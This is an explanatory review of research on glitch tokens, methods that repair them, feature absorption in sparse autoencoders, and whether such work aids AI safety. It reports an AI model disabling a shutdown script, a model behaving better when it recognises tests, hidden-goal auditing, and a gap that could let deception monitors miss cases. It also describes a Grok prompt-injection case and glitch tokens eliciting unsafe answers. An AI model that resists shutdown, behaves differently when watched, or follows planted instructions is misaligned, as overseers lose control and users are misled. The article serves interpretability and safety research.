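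The term "glitch token" is also used for failures that don't involve a model's vocabulary. In February 2025, Fabian Stelzer wrote that he could "insert glitch tokens into Grok 3", xAI's chatbot, by posting on X. One of his posts combined the invented word "FriedGangliaPartyTrap" with hidden instructions. When a user's prompt contained the word, Grok found the post in its search and wrote the haiku that the post asked for. Willison (2025), in *Grok 3 is highly vulnerable to indirect prompt injection*, classes this as prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it retrieves. The invented word works as a search term, so retraining its embedding would not fix the problem, but keeping Grok from following instructions in posts would.

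### Repairs that change the model

A repair that restores the right answer is causal evidence. But a change late in the network can compensate for an earlier fault, so a successful repair may not be where the problem began.

GlitchProber adjusts a model's activations while it runs. It selects MLP neurons that are active for at least 99% of normal tokens, or inactive for at least 99%, and moves their activations towards normal values when a glitch token disturbs them. Fan and colleagues report that this repaired an average of 50.08% of repetition failures across five models, which suggests that the abnormal activations contribute to many of the errors. The other half remained, so either the disturbance extends beyond the selected neurons or the information needed for the right answer was already missing.

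*One bad token spoils the barrel*, which Tang, Qi and colleagues published earlier in 2026, introduced GlitchEdit, a method that changes a glitch token's embedding. It mixes the token's vector with the vectors of one to ten normal neighbours, in varying proportions, and keeps a mixture only if the model's behaviour improves. In the GlitchPatch comparison, it repaired 58.39% of glitch tokens. In a model with separate input and output matrices, the edit changes only the input embedding, so its success is fairly direct evidence that a poor embedding causes many failures. In a model with tied embeddings, the edit also changes the output row, so a repair doesn't show whether the problem was in the token's input or its output.

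Fan and colleagues' GlitchCleaner adds small trainable matrices to the MLPs in the later layers, a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For an original weight matrix *W*, the new one is

*W*′ = *W* + λ (α/*r*) *AB*

*A* and *B* are the small matrices, *r* is their rank (here 4), and α sets the size of the change. The switch λ is 1 if the prompt contains a known glitch token and 0 otherwise, so other prompts run through the original model. The additions make up less than 0.1% of the model's parameters.

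GlitchCleaner repaired 86.88% of repetition failures on average, ranging from 69.38% in Gemma-2b to 94.80% in Mistral-7B. Fan and colleagues trained it on the glitch tokens and their correct answers, then measured the repair rate on those same tokens, so the added weights may have memorised many of the answers. The result therefore can't show that the original fault was in the late MLPs.

In Llama 2, the repair changes only layers 19 to 28, yet the repaired model gives the right string for 4,210 different glitch tokens. It could not do this if all of them had produced the same vector by layer 19. Enough information to tell most of the tokens apart must reach layer 19, so it is too simple to describe the embeddings of most tokens that fail this test as empty.

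### Repairs that change only the tokens

GlitchPatch gives the model the same text in different tokens, without changing the model itself. Tang and colleagues first tried deleting the BPE merge that creates the glitch token, so that the tokenizer leaves the string in smaller pieces.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens repaired | 36.82% | 40.73% |
| Normal tokens broken | 9.73% | 6.48% |
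| Glitch rate before | 17.17% | 11.86% |
| Glitch rate after | 18.91% | 12.74% |

In Llama, the deletions repaired about 8,100 glitch tokens but broke about 10,300 normal ones. This was a large share of the glitch tokens and a small share of the normal tokens, which are far more numerous. Normal tokens break because they share merges with glitch tokens. For example, "rastructure" is a glitch token in Qwen, but the tokenizer also uses it to build "Infrastructure". Without it, "Infrastructure" becomes three tokens, and the model fails the tests on that word.

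GlitchPatch avoids this by running after the tokenizer and replacing only the known glitch tokens in its output, so "Infrastructure" stays whole. It therefore never changes the input for a normal token tested by itself, which explains why Tang and colleagues report that no normal token got worse.

They still had to decide how to split each glitch token. Splitting it into single characters or bytes repaired only 48 to 54% in three models, even with no limit on the number of pieces. Undoing the last merge, but only for the glitch token itself, repaired 38 to 44%. For each glitch token, GlitchPatch therefore considers every way to build the string from normal tokens, picks up to eight promising candidates with a quick estimate, and tests them in full prompts. It scores a candidate as follows:

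*U* = (failures fixed) / 12 − 2 · (successes broken) / (original successes) − 0.02 · (added tokens) / 8

The 12 is the number of test prompts. Suppose the model originally passes four of them. A split that fixes six failures and adds two tokens scores 0.50 − 0.005 = 0.495. If the split also makes the model fail one of the four prompts it originally passed, the score drops by 2 · ¼ = 0.5, to −0.005. GlitchPatch accepts only scores above 0.05, so it would reject this split. The best candidate must also pass three check prompts and four final ones.

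The method repaired an average of 85.10% of glitch tokens across ten models. The table compares this rate with those of the other repairs, which Tang and colleagues ran on the same tokens.

| Method | What it changes | Average in *GlitchCleaner* | Average in *GlitchPatch* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | activations of selected neurons | 50.08% | 24.63% |
| GlitchEdit | the token's embedding | not tested | 58.39% |
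| GlitchCleaner | added weights in late MLPs | 86.88% | 70.73% |
| GlitchPatch | the tokens in the input | not tested | 85.10% |

The two columns cover different models, and the first includes only repetition failures. They still show how much the results depend on who runs the comparison, since each team's method ranks first in its own paper. The speed measurements differ even more. Fan and colleagues' simple version of GlitchProber slowed a model from 66 to 12 tokens per second, while Tang and colleagues report a delay of about 9%.

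GlitchPatch's success is good evidence that the token caused the failure, not the string, because the model can handle the same text with the same weights once the text is split into different tokens. But the result doesn't identify which part of the token's representation was responsible. The new tokens replace the poor embedding, and they also let the model write its answer without using the glitch token's output row.

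Repairs can fix spelling and length failures simply because shorter tokens make letters easier to recover, whether or not the original token was under-trained. In Llama 3.1 8B, GlitchPatch repaired about 82% of the tokens that fail repetition and about 89% of those that fail only spelling or length. Counting spelling and length failures therefore makes the method look slightly better, but the four methods rank in the same order when only repetition counts.

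The main score also favors GlitchPatch, because the score measures repetition, spelling and length, the same skills GlitchPatch tests when choosing each split. Tang and colleagues did word the final tests differently, which guards against splits that work only for one prompt.

They ran three other tasks on 2,000 glitch tokens in each of five models. The models had to answer a question about a named thing, copy a whole sentence, and complete code that uses the token as a name.

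| Task | Original | GlitchCleaner | GlitchPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a named thing | 43.7% | 58.4% | 69.3% |
| Copying a sentence | 39.5% | 53.8% | 65.7% |
| Completing code | 52.6% | 61.3% | 68.3% |

The gains are large and carry over to tasks that the method didn't optimise for, but about a third of the answers are still wrong. Without scores for comparable strings of normal tokens, it is hard to tell how many of the remaining errors come from glitch tokens rather than from obscure names or difficult tasks. GlitchPatch is also a preprint, and Tang and colleagues have promised to release its code on publication, so other groups still need to confirm its results.

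Developers who use GlitchPatch have to rebuild its list of replacements whenever the model or the tokenizer changes. Rebuilding it took between 0.36 and 2.08 hours on eight graphics processors. About 5% of Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens have no alternative split because they are single bytes or other short units, so only a change inside the model can help with them.

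## Whether studying these failures helps AI safety

A miscounted letter rarely hurts anyone, and developers can repair most glitch tokens without knowing what happens inside the model. Studying these failures therefore has safety value only if it helps people detect, predict or prevent harmful behaviour in a way that patching the failures alone would not.

By this definition, getting a model to spell a word before counting its letters is engineering. Showing that a lie-detection tool misses some lies would have safety value, even if it didn't help any model count better.

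There are four arguments that studying these failures helps AI safety. Questions about letters have known answers, which makes them useful for testing interpretability tools. A letter count that a probe can read but the model doesn't report resembles withheld knowledge. Glitch tokens may be a security weakness, and embeddings let outsiders learn about a model's training data.

### Letters as an answer key

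Researchers often check what a feature in a model means by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. This shows whether the feature fires on the right cases, but not how often it fails to fire when it should. Those misses are hard to count for a feature that seems to represent deception, because nobody has a complete list of deceptive cases. Researchers can count them for a feature that represents a word's first letter, because a short program can list every case.

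Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, used this advantage to test sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder computes its feature activations *f* from a model's internal vector *a*, and the rebuilt vector *â* from those activations:

*f* = σ(*W*₁*a* + *b*₁)
*â* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

In the simplest version, σ replaces negative numbers with zero. Training rewards the autoencoder for making *â* close to *a* and for using few features.

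The researchers mainly studied Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with two billion parameters, using autoencoders that Google DeepMind had already released for it. They prompted the model with examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and then asked about a new word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the vectors at the new word, using 80% of the tokens for training and the rest for testing. For each probe, they then picked the autoencoder feature closest to it in direction.

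None of the autoencoders matched the probes. Those that used few features at a time tended to have precise letter features that missed many words, while those that used many caught more words but raised more false alarms.

In one autoencoder for the model's third layer, feature 6510 appears to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it doesn't fire on " short", even though the probe identifies that word's first letter and the model can spell it. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires instead.

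Feature 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly the same amount of the "starts with S" direction to the residual stream.

To find out whether the model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues ran an ablation. They measured how far the score for the right letter exceeded the average score of the other 25:

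*m* = *L*(S) − (1/25) · Σ *L*(other letters)

Zeroing feature 1085 changed *m* far more than zeroing any other feature. After the researchers removed the part of feature 1085 that lies along the probe's direction, zeroing the rest had no significant effect. The model's answer therefore depends on information about the first letter stored in a feature for one particular word.

Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. It differs from feature splitting, as when one autoencoder had separate features for words starting with "L" and words starting with "l". Anyone who finds both features can combine them. Information about an absorbed letter is harder to recover because it can be spread across the features for many individual words.

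### Why the feature goes silent

Absorption comes from the reward for using few features. Suppose the vector for " short" is *s* + *w*, where *s* stands for "starts with S" and *w* for everything else about the word. If *s* and *w* have length 1 and are at right angles, an autoencoder can rebuild the vector in two ways:

| Solution | Features active on " short" | Sum of activations | Rebuilding error |
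|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | *s* and *w* | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 |
| Absorbed | (*s* + *w*)/√2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 0 |

Many autoencoders are trained with a penalty on the sum of activations, so the absorbed solution receives a smaller penalty. It causes no error because "short" always starts with S. If *w* sometimes occurred without *s*, the combined feature would add the letter where it didn't belong.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in artificial data with four features, one active 25% of the time and the others 5%. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one of the rare features occurred only together with the frequent one, the detector for the frequent feature stopped activating whenever the rare one was present. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting.

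They then measured how often absorption happens in language models, using a strict rule. A word counted only if the probe got its first letter right, none of the main features for that letter activated, and ablating one other feature had by far the largest effect. That feature also had to point at least slightly in the probe's direction.

Absorption appeared in every language-model autoencoder the researchers tested, including hundreds for Gemma and some they trained on small Llama and Qwen models. It was more common in autoencoders with more features or fewer active at a time, but changing these settings didn't eliminate it. The true rate is probably higher than measured, because the rule misses cases where several features share the letter or the main feature fires only weakly. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where attention has already moved information about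 the first letter to the end of the prompt.

### From first letters to deception

The result matters for safety because the failure is easy to overlook, and fixing a model's spelling would not have revealed it. A company might monitor a model using a feature that seems to represent deception, judging by the examples that activate it most. If the autoencoder has a separate feature for faking test results, the general feature might not activate when the model fakes them. Chanin and colleagues name deceptive behaviour and bias as areas where such gaps would matter.

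But first letters may be a poor guide to how often this happens with deception. A token's first letter never changes, while whether a statement is deceptive depends on context. It is also unclear whether models represent kinds of deception as special cases of a general feature, so the measured rates can't be applied to a deception monitor. The mechanism doesn't depend on letters, since it also appeared in artificial data that contained none. It requires only that one feature always occurs with another, more common one.

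Knowing how a word is spelled also doesn't show what the model represents. "Short" starts with S, but the model might not represent the S at its third layer, in which case an inactive feature would be correct. Chanin and colleagues needed the probe and the ablation to rule this out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter test, which uses small networks whose weights people have written by hand or compiled from a known program. Researchers then know the right explanation of the whole computation, but only for an artificial model.

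By late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had reduced its work on sparse autoencoders. The team explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had expected classifiers built from a few autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Results on unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model) were also poor. Sharkey and colleagues cite an unlearning study in which the learned features didn't quite match human concepts.

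The DeepMind team still considers autoencoders useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for. When researchers already know what they want to find, the team recommends building a dataset for it. The letter experiments support this advice, since probes trained on labelled examples did better than every autoencoder tested. This agreement doesn't show that the letter experiments influenced DeepMind's decision.

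Chanin and colleagues hoped that other researchers would solve absorption, for example by training a second autoencoder on the first one's features or by building hierarchies into the method. Researchers can easily test such ideas on the team's artificial data. A repaired autoencoder would then have to catch the cases that the original missed in a real model, which researchers can check word by word for first letters.

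### Unreported counts and concealed knowledge

Datta and colleagues and Venkatesh trained probes that could recover a count the model then got wrong. This looks like a harmless version of a serious problem, a system that doesn't report information it has. Venkatesh relates his result to research on whether models represent the truth of a statement even when they answer wrongly. He argues that researchers should find out whether information is missing or blocked before choosing a remedy, because better training may supply what is missing, but fixing a blockage requires finding the component responsible.

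Counting suits this research because anyone can check the answer, such as the number of Rs in "strawberry". By contrast, if a probe indicates that a model has detected a security flaw it didn't mention, people may have no easy way to confirm that the flaw exists.

But an unreported count may have little in common with a concealed fact. Deception involves misleading someone, and a deceptive model might change its answers depending on who is asking or whether it is being tested. The miscounting studies show no sign of this. The probe may also be adding up the letters itself, in which case the model never had the total. Training a probe also requires correct answers, which people may not have when they most need a lie detector.

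Garcia's results for Qwen3-8B show how misleading the comparison could be in practice. Even if the letter-counting probe was right on every question the model got right, the share of questions where only the probe was right is at least

96.8% (probe) − 49.3% (model) = 47.5%

A monitor that treated every disagreement between probe and model as concealment would therefore raise a false alarm on nearly half of these questions.

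Miscounts could still serve as a control group for lie detectors. A good detector should react when a model hides a known fact, but not when it miscounts. Letter questions supply nearly unlimited mistakes of this kind, including some where the model's internal vectors contain enough information for the right answer.

The counting experiments tested only counting and similar tasks, so they can't show whether their findings carry over to detecting deception. More direct evidence comes from work that began with a safety problem. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that in Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had also become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from its internal vectors, the rate rose to about 8%.

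In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model to pursue a hidden goal, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. As with letter counting, the people running the test know the right answer, but here the answer is a goal the model has learned to pursue. This makes the experiment a closer substitute for deception than letter counting is.

Complicated methods aren't always necessary, either. Nanda (2025) points out in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering worked better than more complex techniques in the Claude case. The DeepMind team also studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down while it was solving maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers stated clearly that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.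 They were able to tell confusion from misalignment without a probe.

The team warns that a lie detector could do well on a benchmark by catching only open admissions, such as "I should lie now", and still miss strategic deception. A detector developed on miscounts could fail in a similar way. The argument would be much stronger if a method developed on counting found hidden goals in other models better than simple questioning or an ordinary probe did.

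### Glitch tokens in text that agents read

An AI agent reads web pages, code and database records written by strangers, so it may meet odd strings that its user would never type. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang and colleagues warn that a misread product name or code identifier can cause errors throughout a task. On average, 7.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, contained a token that the tested model had trouble with, compared with 0.6% in GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. The HumanEval figure is more relevant to agents that write software, but both figures use the broad definition, which includes failures to count a token's letters.

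Tang and colleagues tested models on question-answering, copying and coding tasks. The unrepaired models failed at least one task for 70.7% of the sampled glitch tokens, so these tokens can disrupt ordinary work as well as artificial repetition tests.

Some security tests already include glitch tokens. The vulnerability scanner garak, for example, tests whether a language model can repeat strings such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan". A model that doesn't use GPT-2's tokenizer may split these strings into ordinary tokens, so passing the test is little evidence that the model has no glitch tokens of its own.

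Whether glitch tokens also weaken a model's safety training is less clear. Tang and colleagues report that, on average, three models gave unsafe outputs to 23.4% of harmful requests containing a glitch token, and to 6.1% after GlitchPatch repaired the input. They didn't run the same requests without glitch tokens, so the usual rate is unknown. If it is about 6%, the tokens caused most of the unsafe answers. If it is about 23%, the tokens didn't make the models less safe, and the repair helped for some other reason. The repair leaves the text unchanged, so the drop suggests that how a request is split into tokens affects the answer. In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) report a much higher average, 96.36%, before a different repair, and say they told nine AI providers about the problem.

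Attackers may not need glitch tokens, because someone who can put text on a web page can write instructions there in ordinary language, as in the Grok example described earlier. A glitch token gives less control over the result and may have no effect on a model with a different tokenizer. Developers should still repair these tokens, but if the repair removes the danger, most of the benefit comes from the repair. Under the definition of safety value used here, that benefit doesn't count in favour of studying the tokens further.

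A patch gives no advance warning of which inputs will fail. Sharkey and colleagues argue that a limited set of tests can't fully capture a model's behaviour, and that understanding its internals might help predict what it will do in new situations. Land and Bartolo's search is a modest example, using the weights to pick out strings that are likely to fail, before anyone has tried them in a prompt. Standard benchmarks would miss most of these strings.

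The same search for under-trained tokens would probably miss backdoors, which are harmful responses that training has tied to a secret trigger. The search looks for tokens that training barely updated, but a model learns a backdoor from training examples that contain the trigger, and each example updates the embeddings of the trigger's tokens. The trigger could also be an unusual combination of common words, whose tokens are already well trained.

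### Auditing training data from outside

Embeddings can reveal things about a model's training that its developer hasn't published. The embeddings of OpenAI's gpt-oss, for instance, suggest that its training data contained some of the Chinese spam strings described earlier. Outsiders inferred this without access to the data. If a company claimed to have removed a certain kind of material from its training text, a similar check might show that the claim was false.

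The first difficulty is that a string's presence in the vocabulary is evidence only about the tokenizer's training data. *For Those Who May Find Themselves on the Red Team* (2025) reports that Rumbelow and Watkins traced some glitch tokens to public code on GitHub, but this can't show that the model was later trained on that code.

An audit therefore has to rely on the embeddings, which requires the model's weights. The developers of many leading systems don't release these. Researchers can calibrate the method on models with published token counts, such as OLMo, but differences in weight decay and other settings make the results harder to apply to other models.

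Embeddings reveal little about individual documents, which is a more serious limit for safety. Suppose a dangerous text uses a common word 10 times, and the word appears 10 million times in the training data. The text then accounts for one in a million of the word's occurrences, far too small a share to detect from the word's embedding. This method is much better at revealing an odd username than hazardous instructions written in ordinary words.

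Finding a string in the training data also doesn't show what the model can do with it. GPT-5 consistently mistranslated many of the Chinese strings that gpt-oss's embeddings suggest were in the data. For a harmful subject, an auditor would have to test the model's abilities directly. A company that wanted to hide a few embarrassing tokens could also reset their embeddings before releasing the weights, though this would make the model worse at handling those strings.

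Embedding audits can therefore provide clues about how carefully a company filtered its data. A large amount of spam, for example, would be a reason to ask for more information. This is useful for oversight, but it does not directly detect or prevent harmful behaviour.

### How to choose what to study

Sceptics can point out that written reasoning, better-matched training data and retokenization all reduced these failures without anyone locating the faulty parts of a model. Switching off the MLP that Venkatesh blamed for miscounts in Llama-3.2-1B didn't correct any wrong answers.

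Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network by what people can do with the knowledge, such as predicting its behaviour or achieving a practical goal. By that standard, a plausible story about which layer causes a miscount isn't enough. They also complain that interpretability researchers often treat hypotheses as conclusions, and they recommend comparing new tools with good alternatives on tasks not chosen to suit the new tools.

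Another weakness is that the models studied are small. Chanin and colleagues studied models with up to two billion parameters, and the letter-counting experiments of Datta and colleagues went up to nine billion. Google DeepMind says that most existing interpretability techniques struggle with today's important behaviours, which involve large models, complicated environments and long chains of reasoning. Producing one digit in a single run has little in common with these behaviours. Sharkey and colleagues warn that research on toy models, or on selected tasks in larger ones, may produce methods that fail in more realistic settings.

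Sharkey and colleagues still see value in studying simple systems, and they want interpretability to have an equivalent of biology's fruit fly. Biologists learned a great deal from fruit flies, partly because many groups could study the same animal and check one another's results. The equivalent models would be open, cheap to run and representative of other systems, with public training data and several versions trained from different random starting points. Sharkey and colleagues also recommend pursuing scientific and practical goals at the same time.

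The DeepMind team has a more specific procedure. Researchers choose a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help prepare for advanced AI, and then a "proxy task" that measures progress towards it on current models. Success on the task should make them more confident that they are nearing the goal. The team doesn't rule out toy models or very small language models, but it asks researchers who use them for a more convincing connection to safety.

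It also recommends limiting time spent on open-ended exploration, on the grounds that researchers easily become absorbed in interesting but unimportant problems. The team aims to see within two weeks whether a direction is promising. If researchers reach the end of the agreed period without a proxy task, they should extend it at most once.

One commenter on the post objects that such planning can discourage major discoveries, and doubts that Newton or Darwin could have predicted the effects of their work. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and says its members disagree about how much of it the field needs. But the team still thinks researchers do too much of it because they enjoy it. The discovery of glitch tokens partly supports the commenter, since Rumbelow and Watkins found them while working on something else. However, that doesn't show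 how much further research on glitch tokens is worthwhile.

Research on letters and tokens could meet the DeepMind team's standard if it included tests such as these, which are suggestions and not taken from the post:

| Subject | Safety goal | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Feature absorption | find gaps in a deception monitor | Plant several kinds of deception in a model and compare how many an autoencoder feature and a linear probe miss |
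| Unreported counts | tell mistakes from concealment | Run a lie detector on letter miscounts and on models with known hidden goals |
| Glitch tokens | make agents more reliable | Give agents the same tasks with and without glitch tokens, and with ordinary strings of similar length |
| Embedding audits | check claims about training data | Predict which strings were in the data of a model whose data is public, then count them |

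Each test could weaken the case for the research it is meant to support. If the autoencoder feature catches at least as much planted deception as the probe does, absorption may matter less for monitoring than the first-letter experiments suggest. If a lie detector reacts to miscounts as strongly as to hidden goals, developers shouldn't use it to accuse a model of lying.
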